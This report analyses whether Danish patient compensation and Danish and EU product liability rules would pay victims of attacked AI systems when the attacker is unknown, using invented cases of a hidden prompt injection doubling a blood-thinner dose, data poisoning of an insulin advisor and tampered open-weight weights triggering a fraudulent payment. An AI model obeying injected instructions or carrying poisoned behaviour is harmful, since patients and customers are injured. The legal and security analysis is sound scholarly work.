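# Compensating harm from attacked AI systems when the attacker is unknown: what Danish and EU liability rules can do

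## The question and the terms it needs

When a computer system injures someone, liability law determines who has to pay. If the injury results from a deliberate attack, the attacker would naturally be the one to pay, but people who attack computer systems mostly stay hidden. The victim then needs money from a hospital, a manufacturer, an insurer or a public fund instead. Under Danish law, a patient injured by failing hospital equipment gets compensation whatever caused the failure. Under EU product liability law, which lets people claim from the makers of unsafe products, weak cybersecurity can now make software defective. It is less clear whether these rules would also help people harmed by an attacked AI system, and three invented cases show why.

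### Three attacks

A Danish hospital uses an AI system to draft medication doses. The system reads a patient's record, including a referral letter from an outside clinic. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system reading it to double the patient's dose of blood thinner. The system drafts the doubled dose, and a doctor with forty drafts to review approves it. The patient has a bleed in the brain and survives with lasting damage. Weeks later, a technician finds the hidden instruction. The letter had passed through the clinic's record system, a document-conversion service and a referral portal, and nobody learns who wrote the hidden instruction.

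Researchers have manipulated medical chatbots into giving unsafe advice in tests. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted hostile text into 108 simulated patient conversations and got unsafe treatment advice in 102 of them, though mainly from small commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), a security firm got a medical chatbot to triple an opioid dose, and the company replied that its prescribing programmes exclude such drugs whatever the chatbot writes.

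In the second case, a woman with diabetes buys a device for use at home that reads her glucose sensor and advises her how much insulin to take. The advice comes from an AI model that the manufacturer occasionally improves over the internet. Someone gains access to the manufacturer's training data, the examples from which the model learns, and alters them so that the next version recommends too much insulin when the evening readings follow a certain pattern. The manufacturer's test results look normal, and it releases the update. The woman takes the recommended dose, loses consciousness and breaks a hip.

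In the third case, a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, make payments for its customers. The agent runs on an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer released a sound model, but somebody else altered the weights and put the changed copy on a public download site, where the company got it. Months later, the agent receives an invoice containing a particular phrase and sends 200,000 kroner of a private customer's money to an account that is empty by the next morning. The customer's loss is purely financial, which matters a good deal in liability law.

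### Safety failures, security failures and the attacks

A *safety failure* is harm from a system that goes wrong without anyone intending it to, while a *security failure* is harm from a system that goes wrong because someone deliberately interfered with it. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) lists examples of both. A surgical robot's movements can drift because belts loosen and gears wear, or go astray because someone on the network has taken over the signals between the surgeon's console and the robot, as researchers did on an experimental machine. The patient may have the same wound in both cases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws a similar line for AI by leaving ordinary inaccuracy out of its catalogue of attacks.

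With AI systems, it is harder to tell an attack from a failure. A dosing system might double a dose because of a hidden instruction or because it misread a harmless sentence about last month's prescription, and the doctor would see the same draft either way. It is also unclear whether a system has failed at all when it follows a hidden instruction, since it is designed to read texts and act on them.

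*Prompt injection* is text placed in material an AI system reads that the system treats as an instruction. David C explains it with a recruitment tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An employer tells a language model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the employer's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next, with no built-in boundary between the instruction and the material to be judged. The applicant doesn't have to break into the employer's computers, just as whoever wrote the referral letter didn't have to break into the hospital's. Injected text can also arrive in documents other than letters and CVs. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built test cases around doctored medical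 reference documents that a system looks up for itself.

A *poisoned update* is new software, training data or model weights corrupted before they reach the user. In the insulin case the attacker changed the training data, which NIST calls data poisoning. An attacker with access to the finished model could instead have changed its weights directly. Either way, the harmful version comes through the manufacturer's update channel, which the user has good reason to trust, and reaches every device that installs it. The manufacturer may honestly believe it shipped an improvement. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that standard tests can fail to tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

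*Model tampering* is an unauthorised change to a model's weights or settings after someone has supplied it. Security writers often use "model poisoning" for any malicious change to the weights, whenever it happens. The timing matters for liability because a manufacturer can more easily deny responsibility for a change made after it supplied the product. The payment case is hard to classify because somebody changed the model after the developer released it but before it reached the company. This report counts it as tampering because the developer had first supplied a sound version, but the company's customer could fairly say that this is no concern of theirs.

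### Three routes to money

All three victims could in principle sue the attacker, and the claim would be easy if the attacker were known and solvent. Otherwise, they have to seek compensation from another source.

In a *negligence claim*, the victim has to identify a person or organisation, show that it was less careful than it should have been and that this caused the injury, and prove what the injury cost. The hospital patient might argue that the hospital should have stripped hidden text out of incoming letters, or that the doctor should have noticed the dose. The payment customer might argue that the company should have checked where its copy of the model came from. These arguments are reasonable but hard to prove, partly because the logs and design documents belong to the other side. A hospital that took every sensible precaution would owe nothing for negligence, even if an attack still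 succeeded.

In a *product liability claim*, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, only damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. A *defect* is a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the dispute is about the product's safety rather than the manufacturer's conduct. An EU directive of 1985 created this kind of claim across the Union, and its 2024 replacement covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The woman with the insulin device would need to show that it was less safe than it should have been, without having to find out who at the manufacturer left the training data unguarded. The manufacturer might answer that no device is safe against a determined criminal.

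*No-fault compensation* is payment for a defined kind of injury without proof that anyone was careless. The victim must show that the injury fits the definition and that it came from a covered event, such as medical treatment, and not from the illness itself. In Denmark the Patient Compensation Association (Patienterstatningen) decides such claims for treatment injuries, and one of its rules, which the hospital patient would hope to use, covers injuries from equipment that fails. The weakness of this route is that a person whose loss falls outside the definition gets nothing, even if someone else was at fault.

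### Paying the victim, bearing the cost, preventing the next attack

A rule that compensates victims well may do nothing to determine who finally bears the loss, or to stop the same attack from working again next month. Suppose a public scheme pays the hospital patient within a year. That settles the matter for her, but the public bears the loss unless the scheme has *recourse*, a right to recover the money from someone responsible. If nobody uses that right, the maker of the dosing system has lost nothing over the hidden line and has less reason to fix the weakness. A lawsuit against the maker might give it a stronger reason, but could also take years and leave the patient with nothing.

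Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja give an example of this, though they don't quite treat it as a problem. One of their reasons for thinking that Danish law copes well with attacks on surgical robots is that the manufacturer drops out as a party when the patient chooses public compensation over a lawsuit. This certainly suits the manufacturer and may suit the patient, but it is hard to see how it makes the next robot safer. The pressure to improve safety would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from regulators. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja call regulators' powers over manufacturers under EU medical device law "immense".

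### Who the missing attacker is, and why nobody finds them

An *unidentified attacker* is one whose identity is not established well enough for a lawsuit. Whoever wrote the hidden line in the referral letter is an example. Even a strongly suspected attacker remains unidentified without both a name and enough evidence for a court.

A victim may go unpaid even when the attacker is known, because the attacker has no money or lives in a country that will not extradite him. But the victim then has proof that a crime took place, and perhaps a judgment against the attacker, and some compensation schemes depend on such proof. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja set identified attackers aside as a matter for criminal prosecution and the civil suits that follow it, so their conclusions concern only unidentified ones.

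There may also be no human attacker. The line in the letter could be a note between programs, left over from the clinic's software and never meant for the hospital. Another AI system could also have written it during a task without anyone asking for it. Nobody intended harm in either case, so this is a safety failure, but the technician who opens the file finds the same white-on-white text as in an attack. A victim who cannot find the attacker may therefore be unable to show that there was one.

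Attribution, or tying an attack to a person, often fails. One reason is that attackers work through other people's machines. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe an attacker who takes over an internet-connected light bulb in an operating theatre and changes the lighting slightly, so that a robot's image recognition goes wrong. The attacker never has contact with the robot. Digital traces also disappear quickly, and those that survive often lead abroad. AI adds further difficulties. A sentence hidden in a document may carry no mark of its author, and a tampered model can cause incidents while leaving, in Goh and colleagues' words, "no obvious trace of upstream tampering".

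Germany publishes unusually clear figures on how often police solve cybercrimes. According to *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the yearly survey by the federal police (Bundeskriminalamt), police recorded 207,888 cybercrimes in 2025 that did damage in Germany while the perpetrator was abroad or in an unknown place, and solved 2.0 percent of them. They solved 31.4 percent of the 126,034 cases in which the perpetrator had acted inside Germany, which makes about 13 percent overall. A case counts as solved when the police know the identity of at least one suspect, even if that suspect has not been convicted or has no money. The 2.0 percent figure includes both attackers who are unknown and attackers who are merely out of reach, although the Bundeskriminalamt notes that the perpetrator's location is unknown in the great majority of these cases.

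Most of those crimes injured nobody, and the police might try harder if a patient had suffered brain damage, but the evidence from Norway is not encouraging. Riksadvokaten's *Cyberundersøkelse 2024* (2025), a review by the country's chief prosecutor of a year's hacking cases, found that the police dropped about 97 percent of them, never investigated most, and did not give serious cases enough priority. Many of the complaints were weak, such as those from private individuals who had lost a social media account, but every complaint from a business or public body gave some reason to think a crime had happened.

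The customer in the payment case would do no better by waiting for an arrest. Danish police received 42,041 reports of IT-related economic crime in 2024 and shelved 39,437 cases that year, some of them reported earlier, according to the justice ministry's reply to parliament, *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 445 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (Justitsministeriet, 2025). The reply does not break the shelved cases down by reason, so it is unclear how many were shelved because police had no suspect.

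### The thesis under test

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja used the case of surgical robots to argue that Danish law deals well with cyberattacks by unidentified attackers, because compensation depends on the injury and very little on whether a safety or security failure caused it. This report tests whether such rules, together with EU product liability law, would also compensate people harmed by AI systems attacked through prompt injection, poisoned updates or model tampering.

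## Danish patient compensation for equipment failure

The Danish side of that argument depends on one line in the Act on Complaints and Compensation in Health Care, which entitles patients to compensation when faults or failures in equipment cause an injury. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om klage- og erstatningsadgang inden for sundhedsvæsenet*, the consolidated text of August 2024, combines the Act with its earlier amendments. How much the line helps the victim of an attack depends heavily on the sections around it.

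### Who can claim, and on what grounds

Section 19 covers patients injured in Denmark in connection with examination or treatment, and the survivors of patients who die. The treatment can take place in a hospital, in an ambulance or with an authorised health professional such as a general practitioner. The Act also covers some patients treated abroad with Danish public money. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that an attack on a surgical robot could injure the operator as well as the patient, but a surgeon injured this way is not a patient and has to rely on other rules.

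Donors, and people who volunteer for medical research that isn't part of their own treatment, count as patients too, and they have an easier time with proof. Under section 22 they get compensation for any injury that the donation or trial may have caused, unless another cause is more likely than not. An ordinary patient has to show that the injury more likely than not came about in one of the four ways listed in section 20:

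1. An experienced specialist in the field would have acted differently in the circumstances, and the patient would then have escaped the injury (the *specialist rule*).
2. The injury is due to faults or failures in technical apparatus, instruments or other equipment used in or in connection with the examination or treatment (the *equipment-failure rule*).
3. With hindsight, another available method would have avoided the injury and treated the illness just as well.
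4. The patient has an infection or other complication that goes beyond what a patient should reasonably have to tolerate, considering how serious and rare it is and how ill the patient already was (the *reasonableness rule*).

Unlike the specialist rule, the equipment-failure rule does not require comparing what the staff did with what a very good doctor would have done. If a ventilator stops, the patient has the same claim whether the hospital skipped a service, a part wore out early or there was a fault that nobody could have known about.

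The government has confirmed this broad reading. In January 2019 Parliament's health committee asked how patients get compensation for faults in medical products that nobody knew about when the product was approved. The health ministry replied that the rule covers every kind of equipment failure, whatever its cause (Nørby and Krems, 2019, *SUU Alm.del*). The cause need not be a defect in the product liability sense, and the product need not have been recalled. A patient can also get compensation when the failure stems from something that happened after the product went on the market.

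This last point helps victims of cyberattacks, because an attack on a robot usually comes long after its sale. A manufacturer that supplied a sound robot in 2020 may have a good defence if somebody hacks the robot in 2026, but the patient's claim under the Act doesn't depend on the manufacturer having done anything wrong.

A minister's answer does not bind the courts. The committee was thinking of hidden product faults, and the answer does not mention sabotage. But the answer is consistent with the wording of the Act, which does not mention causes, so excluding attacks would require reading an exception into the rule.

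### When a failure leads to no compensation

Patients cannot get compensation for broken equipment that did not harm them. Styrelsen for Patientklager's *Årsberetning Ankenævnet for Patienterstatningen 2025* (2026), the annual report of the board that hears appeals in these cases, describes a patient whose dentist broke a root file (a thin instrument for cleaning out the root of a tooth) during treatment. The board thought an experienced dentist would have started with a finer file, but it refused compensation because the patient's infection was in a different root and the broken file had not caused it. The board assessed the case by the specialist standard even though an instrument had snapped, so the line between poor equipment and poor use of it is not always obvious.

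Many cyberattacks would lead to no compensation because they would not cause a treatment injury. The attackers Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe may want to hurt a patient, but they may also want to find out which operation a patient is having or to copy the robot's algorithm. A patient whose privacy is breached has been wronged, but has not suffered a treatment injury caused by equipment failure.

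Injuries with several causes are easier to bring under the Act. In September 2025 the Danish Supreme Court ruled on the case of a patient who developed a rare chronic pain disorder after treatment for a cat bite. The appeals board had attributed the disorder to the bite. The Medico-Legal Council, which advises Danish courts on medicine, thought it more than 50 percent likely that the bite and the necessary treatment had triggered it together. According to Styrelsen for Patientklager, the court found that the disorder would not have occurred without both, and that this was enough to establish a causal link to the treatment.

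The case fell under the reasonableness rule and did not involve equipment, but the court's reasoning should help a patient whose injury comes partly from an attacked machine and partly from the illness, or from a doctor who failed to notice that something was wrong. The patient would need to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the equipment failure, but not that the failure was the only cause.

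Section 21 adds limits for three kinds of injury, including diagnostic injuries and accidents. A patient harmed by a wrong or missed diagnosis can use only the specialist rule and the equipment-failure rule. Someone whose tumour was missed because a scanner failed can therefore still claim under the equipment-failure rule, but can't fall back on the reasonableness rule. For accidents that don't involve equipment failure, such as a fall in a corridor, the patient gets compensation only if the accident happened at the hospital during a course of treatment and the hospital would probably be liable under ordinary law.

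The third limit is that injuries due to the properties of a medicine belong to a separate scheme in the same Act, mainly for side effects. Section 42 excludes mistakes in prescribing or dispensing from that scheme. A patient who bleeds after taking twice the right dose of blood thinner would therefore normally have to claim for a treatment injury and show that the equipment failed or that a specialist would have caught the mistake.

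### What an award looks like

Under section 24, the ordinary Danish rules on damages determine the size of the award. *Har du fået det værre af behandling eller medicin*, a leaflet for patients from the Patient Compensation Association (Patienterstatningen), lists the compensable losses as lost earnings, lost earning capacity, permanent injury, pain and suffering, and health expenses and other losses. The association then subtracts a deductible, which was 8,930 kroner in 2025.

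Suppose a surgical robot moves suddenly during an operation and injures a patient, who spends four months off work and never fully recovers. The Association accepts the claim under the equipment-failure rule and arrives at these amounts, which are invented for the example:

| Item | Kroner |
|---|---:|
| Lost earnings | 90,000 |
| Permanent injury | 160,000 |
| Pain and suffering | 30,000 |
| Medicine, physiotherapy and transport | 20,000 |
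| Total loss | 300,000 |
| Deductible (2025 level) | −8,930 |
| **Payment** | **291,070** |

This patient loses only about 3 percent to the deductible. A patient with a loss of 12,000 kroner would get 3,070, and one with a loss of 8,000 would get nothing. The scheme could therefore pay very little after an attack that caused a thousand patients a week of minor harm each, even though the total harm was large.

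In November 2025 the government sent out a draft bill to replace the fixed deductible with a percentage of each award. Danske Regioner, the association of Danish regions, welcomed the proposal in its *Svar på høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov* (2025) as fairer to patients with small awards. The draft capped the deductible at 14,000 kroner, so the patient in the example would get at least 286,000 kroner. Statsministeriet, the prime minister's office, put the bill on the government's programme for February 2026, so anyone claiming now would need to check which model applies.

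The Danish parliament, Folketinget, introduced the deductible in 2018 to finance wider cover and the protection of compensation already paid out, according to a minister's answer it published. Under section 33a, which provides that protection, nobody can reclaim an award unless the patient knowingly gave false information or held something back, and this affected the outcome. If investigators discover three years later that the robot had worked properly and something else caused the injury, the patient keeps the money. This protection is valuable after a cyberattack, when the cause is often uncertain.

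### Who pays, and whom the patient can still sue

Under section 29, whoever is responsible for the treatment pays the compensation. For a public hospital, this is normally the region that runs it, and for a general practitioner, the region where the practice is located. Private hospitals pay for patients who come to them outside the public system, and must have insurance. The regions, the municipalities and the state may pay from their own budgets instead of taking out insurance.

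Under section 30 of the Act, the minister lays down rules for insurers and self-insuring authorities to pay jointly when nobody can identify the responsible institution with reasonable certainty. The section was almost certainly not written for cyberattacks, but it means that a patient treated in several places need not lose the claim just because nobody can establish where things went wrong.

In return, section 26 bars a patient who has received compensation, or is entitled to it, from suing anyone else for the same loss. This rules out such a lawsuit against the hospital and, if the section is read literally, even against the attacker.

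Section 27 protects hospitals and health professionals from recourse claims unless they caused the injury intentionally or through gross negligence. It does not protect outsiders, so a region that has paid a patient may be able to recover the money from an attacker who is later identified.

Section 28 lifts both the bar on lawsuits and the limit on recourse to the extent that somebody is liable under the Danish Product Liability Act. A patient may therefore still sue the manufacturer of a defective robot, and a region that has compensated the patient may still seek recourse from the manufacturer. The patient can't collect twice for the same loss.

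The exception covers only liability under that statute. If a company maintains the hospital's network but supplies no product, the patient cannot sue it for a loss that the scheme covers, however carelessly it let an attacker in. The region might have a recourse claim against the company.

### How the Association handles a claim

The insurers and the self-insuring regions and municipalities jointly own the Patient Compensation Association. This might worry patients, because the organizations that pay compensation also run the body that awards it. But the Association must follow the rules of public administration, and patients can appeal to a board chaired by a judge.

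A claim takes much less work than a lawsuit. Under section 23, health professionals who learn of an injury that may qualify for compensation must tell the patient and, where necessary, help with the claim. The Association then investigates the case itself. Under section 37, it can demand hospital records, police reports and other information free of charge, normally within 30 days. Those who must comply include hospitals, doctors, authorities, insurers and "others concerned". Equipment manufacturers may hold the only logs that would reveal an attack, but the section doesn't name them, so they could dispute whether they are among the "others".

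The appeals board decides cases on paper and depends heavily on the medical record. In a 2025 case, it said it normally trusts the record because the law requires health professionals to keep one and they are presumed to write it around the time of the examination. This is sensible for most disputes, but less so when equipment may have been manipulated, because the record may show only what the machine displayed. Each panel has a judge, two experts appointed by the health authority, and seven members from the legal profession, the regions, the municipalities, the insurers and organisations for patients, disabled people and consumers. No seat is reserved for someone with knowledge of computer security.

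The Association received 16,621 new claims for treatment injuries in 2025, up from 10,770 in 2021, according to Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026). Part of the increase comes from dental injuries, which it took over from the dentists' own scheme in July 2024, but claims rose by about a third even without them. It made 13,913 decisions on whether patients were entitled to compensation and accepted 25 percent. It also made 7,212 decisions on amounts and awarded 899 million kroner, or about 125,000 per decision.

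Very few of the accepted claims concerned equipment. These are the numbers for physical and psychiatric treatment together, added up from Patienterstatningen:

| Ground for accepting the claim | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist rule | 1,554 | 1,305 | 1,914 | 1,937 | 2,470 |
| Reasonableness rule | 686 | 572 | 759 | 763 | 922 |
| Donors and research participants | 93 | 158 | 59 | 69 | 52 |
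| Equipment-failure rule | 19 | 16 | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| Accidents | 15 | 14 | 28 | 17 | 14 |
| Another method would have avoided the injury | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **2,370** | **2,067** | **2,791** | **2,810** | **3,482** |

The equipment-failure rule accounts for 100 of 13,520 accepted claims over five years, or 0.7 percent. It's unclear why the share is so small. Equipment may rarely injure patients, or patients and doctors may fail to recognise equipment failures. The Association may also accept some claims under the specialist rule even though equipment played a part, as it could have done with the dentist's file if the file had caused harm.

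The figures also don't show whether the Association has ever decided a claim caused by a cyberattack. They record which rule each successful patient relied on but not why the equipment failed, understandably, since the rule makes the cause irrelevant. If a hacker harmed one of the hundred patients, that case would be counted together with those caused by worn-out parts. None of the six cases that the appeals board chose to describe in its report for 2025 involved an attack, but six cases out of more than 3,500 are too few to support a conclusion about the rest.

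Patients can appeal the Association's decision, but the appeals board took 7.2 months on average in 2025, above the political target of six and on top of the Association's own processing time. The board changed 313 decisions, or 11 percent of those it reviewed, 152 in the patient's favour and 140 against. A patient can then go to court. The courts decided 48 cases brought against the board that year and changed its decision in 13.

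### The argument from surgical robots

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that the Danish system can "adequately deal with attacks on surgical robots". They reason that a surgical robot is a *cyberphysical system*, one in which computers and physical parts are so closely linked that interfering with the software can move the physical parts. An attack can therefore injure a patient in the same way as a mechanical breakdown. Danish law treats the two causes alike, and the manufacturer is no longer a party when the patient chooses public compensation.

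They divide *adversarial failures*, their term for security failures, into six kinds. In a *manipulation attack*, the attacker secretly changes the robot's instructions. Researchers have done this to an experimental robot by injecting false user inputs or false motor commands, which made it jump suddenly or stop. This required access to the surgeon's console or the control software. In *subverting robotic control*, the attacker uses the network to delay or change messages between the surgeon and the robot, or to take full control of the robot. Another kind is *reprogramming the robot*.

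A patient injured in any of these ways could try to show that the equipment failed or that an experienced specialist would have prevented the injury. The equipment-failure rule is the better choice if the robot visibly jumped or stopped. The specialist rule might help if the robot behaved oddly for several minutes and the surgeon carried on. But that rule takes account of the circumstances, and a skilled attacker would try to keep even an excellent surgeon from noticing anything.

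The claim that Danish law ignores the difference between safety and security causes is well supported. Section 20 doesn't distinguish between them, and Nørby and Krems stated plainly that the cause doesn't matter. But this helps the patient only if the equipment has failed, and the Act doesn't define "failure".

If an attacker hijacks the connection and steers the robot into an artery, the motors, joints and software may all have worked perfectly, since the robot carried out the commands it received. A region that wanted to avoid paying could argue that the robot didn't fail, just as a car hasn't broken down because a thief is driving it. The patient could answer that a surgical robot is supposed to follow the surgeon, so one that follows a stranger has failed at its main task. The patient has the better argument, especially as the rule covers equipment used "in connection with" treatment,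 which could include the network and the console. Still, the minister's answer doesn't settle the point, because it deals with why equipment fails, not what counts as failure. This doubt is greater for an AI system that obeys a hidden instruction in a document it was built to read.

Proving that the equipment failed may be harder than meeting the definition of equipment failure. A technician can photograph a snapped belt after the operation, but a robot that somebody hijacked for forty seconds may pass every test the next morning. The patient doesn't have to prove that there was an attack, but does have to show that the equipment more likely than not failed. If the robot's logs are missing and the surgeon isn't sure what happened, the Association may conclude that the injury was an ordinary complication. The patient could still get compensation under the reasonableness rule if the complication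 was serious and rare enough. This fallback could be important, since the Association accepted about 37 times as many claims under the reasonableness rule as under the equipment-failure rule from 2021 to 2025.

Section 28 preserves the manufacturer's product liability, both towards the patient and towards whoever paid the patient. The manufacturer is not a party when the Association decides a claim between a patient and a region, but it avoids liability only if nobody brings a product liability claim or if its product was not defective. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja are therefore less convincing when they write that liability "can be removed from the manufacturer".

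Injuries might also lead to safer treatment through the scheme's reporting duty, but this channel is weak. The August 2024 text requires a region that has had to pay compensation more than the average to inform the Danish Patient Safety Authority. Such reports would point to a hospital with many injuries rather than to a robot model that fails in several hospitals. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om klage- og erstatningsadgang* (2024), a bill that went through its second reading in December 2024, proposed abolishing this duty.

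It is less clear how far their argument extends beyond robots. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja have no doubt that many systems for prescribing medication are also cyberphysical systems, even if they barely interact with the physical world. That would put a dosing system in the same technical category as a robot, but the Act doesn't use that category. It refers to apparatus, instruments and other equipment, and a patient would have to persuade the Association that software is one of these.

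If attacks became common and expensive, politicians might want to limit the cover. The Act gives the minister a general power to specify which injuries it covers, but it expressly lets the minister exempt injuries only under the rule about alternative methods. Excluding cyberattacks entirely would therefore probably require a vote in Parliament. A milder option would be a cap like the one in the Act's scheme for medicine injuries, which pays at most 150 million kroner a year and 100 million for a series of injuries with the same cause. If the money runs out, every patient with an unpaid claim gets proportionally less. The rules on treatment injuries contain no such ceiling on what patients can receive.

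## Suing a manufacturer in Danish courts under the older rules

The compensation scheme leaves the manufacturer's product liability in place, so an injured patient can still sue the robot's maker. For someone injured by a device she bought herself, a lawsuit may be the only way to get compensation.

Most of these lawsuits will fall under the older rules for years to come. The 2024 directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so every surgical robot and insulin device now in use stays under the 1985 directive and the Danish Product Liability Act of 1989, which implements it. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers, the justice ministry published a draft of a new act in January 2026 and intended it to take effect in December. Claims under the old Act lapse ten years after the manufacturer put the product into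 circulation, so someone injured by a robot delivered in early December 2026 could still sue under that Act in 2036. Danish courts have also developed their own liability rules based on negligence, under which the outer time limit for personal injury claims is 30 years.

### What the claimant must prove

The justice ministry explained the Act's strict liability in its notes to the bill, printed in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om produktansvar* (1988). The ministry thought it unreasonable for whoever happened to be injured to bear the loss when the manufacturer could spread the cost over all its customers through the price. This reasoning applies quite well to cyberattacks, since a patient can do nothing about a robot's security.

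The notes add that courts may not relieve the claimant of proving the damage, the defect and the causal link, but remain free to decide how much evidence is enough. The claimant need not have bought the product. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite a judgment from 1960, U.1960.576H, in which two hospital patients held the maker of oxygen equipment directly liable. (The "U" stands for the Danish weekly law reports, and the last letter for the court: "H" for the Supreme Court, "Ø" for the Eastern High Court.)

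The Act covers movable things and electricity but, as Chambers notes, doesn't expressly cover software. The software inside a robot is presumably part of the robot, but a dosing program that a hospital runs on its own computers may not be a product. The Act also doesn't cover services such as maintenance and repair, or purely financial losses, because it compensates only for personal injury, the loss of a breadwinner and damage to private property. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja would also exclude a robot that nobody could move without destroying it. That exclusion is doubtful, since the bill's definition includes movable things that have become part of a building.

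How much safety people may expect of a product depends, among other things, on its marketing, its foreseeable use and when it went into circulation. A product doesn't become defective just because somebody later sells a better one. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja suggest that patients may expect an operation to fail only through the operator's mistakes or through mechanical or safety failures, never through an attack. Every successful attack would then prove a defect, which is hard to reconcile with their own view that manufacturers can't prevent some attacks. A court would more plausibly ask whether the robot had reasonable protection against attacks known when it was sold. A robot that obeyed commands without checking where they came from would probably fail that test.

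A Danish court can order the manufacturer to hand over its design documents if the claimant explains which issues they bear on. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can draw adverse conclusions. The 2024 directive goes further and requires courts to presume a defect in some such cases.

### The manufacturer's defences

Under section 7 of the Act, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves, for example, that it never put the product into circulation or that mandatory public rules caused the defect. It is also not liable if the defect probably wasn't there when it put the product into circulation.

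This last defence is the obvious reply to a claim about a cyberattack, because the robot worked well until somebody broke in. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja say little about it. The claimant could answer that the defect was the weakness that let the attacker in, which the robot had from the start. This answer is good for a robot with poor built-in security. It is weaker for a poisoned update, because the device may have been sound when the customer bought it, and the manufacturer could call the update a maintenance service.

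A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of circulation made it impossible to discover the defect. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja stress that the relevant knowledge is that of the whole industry, so a manufacturer can't plead its own ignorance. They would reject the defence for *zero-day attacks*, which use flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, because such attacks are always foreseeable. They would keep it for extraordinary cases such as future attacks with quantum computers. Their conclusion on zero-day attacks is probably right, but the defence under the Act depends on whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect, not on whether some defect was foreseeable. Known testing methods would reveal many software flaws, so the defence should fail for those.

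Danish law also recognises *systemic damage*, meaning harm from a danger that is known and unavoidable. A product with such a danger is not defective. The ministry's notes mention tobacco, spirits and medicines with side effects. In U.2015.572H, a smoker with cancer lost a case against a cigarette manufacturer because everyone knew the danger and smokers could not avoid it.

For surgical robots, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think this defence would usually fail. The public doesn't know that a particular robot is open to attack, and knowing in general that hackers exist isn't enough. They also think manufacturers can build suitable defences against most attacks, except perhaps those that hijack the connection between surgeon and robot.

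The argument that the danger is not known may weaken as attacks become familiar or manufacturers print warnings about them. The dispute would then be about whether the danger was avoidable. The maker of a system built on a language model might have a better argument than a robot maker that it was not, since prompt injection exploits the way these models process text. But the maker could have limited what the system may do without a human check, so a weakness in the model doesn't make the injury unavoidable.

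### Proving the link indirectly

Sometimes log files show directly how an attack led to an injury. Without them, the claimant has to argue that nothing but the attack could have caused the injury. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja contrast two Supreme Court cases in which claimants tried this argument.

In U.1939.16H, a farmer's cattle died the week after eating black treacle, a feed supplement. The cattle that had not eaten this producer's treacle survived. Vets at the time couldn't establish the poisoning clinically, but an expert showed that the dead animals had been healthy and that the farmer had neither overfed nor otherwise harmed them. The producer called this insufficient proof but didn't explain why. The court could find no other reason for the deaths and ruled for the farmer.

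In U.2003.1706H, a grower's roses became distorted in peat from the defendant. Both sides agreed that the plants had lacked oxygen, and the distortion stopped when the grower switched to another peat. But an expert found the defendant's peat fit for use. The court ruled against the grower, holding that the improvement didn't prove that the peat had caused the damage or that it differed from what the parties had agreed on.

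The farmer had a comparison group, and the opposing party had no explanation for the harm. The grower could only compare earlier results with later ones, and an expert had cleared the peat. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that a patient injured by an attacked robot is closer to the farmer. On their reading, the grower's problem was that the same product had supposedly turned bad suddenly, whereas poor defences are a lasting weakness. But the patient still has to prove that the defences were poor, and if the hijacked robot later passes every test, the patient's case looks a lot like the grower's.

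The evidence could be better after a poisoned update to thousands of insulin devices. An expert could compare users who installed the update with similar users who hadn't yet, much as the farmer compared his cattle. If the only evidence were that users got better after the manufacturer withdrew the update, their position would be closer to the grower's.

A case about a burning cooker hood gives claimants some further support. The law firm NJORD reports that the Western High Court accepted that the hood's motor had an original defect because expert examinations had revealed no other possible cause of the fire. When a robot is hacked, however, the hacker is an obvious other cause. Even after ruling out the surgeon and worn parts, the patient has to show that the attack succeeded because of a defect in the robot and not, for example, because of a password stolen from the hospital.

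Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja propose using *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") to put pressure on the manufacturer. Once the patient has shown that no human error caused the injury, the manufacturer has to offer an explanation. If it blames an ordinary safety defect, it may be liable for that instead, and if it stays silent, they expect the court to hold the silence against it. This may work against a manufacturer that refuses to cooperate, but it would be much harder to win against one that hands over its logs and brings an expert to vouch for the robot.

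### Negligence and its four conditions

A claimant who can't use the Act, or whose claim under it has lapsed, can sue for negligence. Danish courts require that the defendant was careless, that the claimant suffered a loss that can be measured in money, that the carelessness caused the loss, and that the causal link is *adequate*, which roughly means that the loss wasn't too remote or freakish.

Judges used to measure carelessness against an imaginary prudent person, but they increasingly ask whether the defendant broke a rule or a professional norm. They also expect more of professionals. In U.2010.1350H, a fire broke out after a company installed ventilation equipment. The company knew from experience that the smoke cartridges were defective, and the court found it careless. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja infer that a robot manufacturer must do everything it can against known kinds of attack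 and prove that it has done so. This goes further than the case supports, because the ventilation company knew about a specific defect, not just a general risk of fire. A manufacturer that ignored a security researcher's report about its own robot would be closer to the ventilation company's position.

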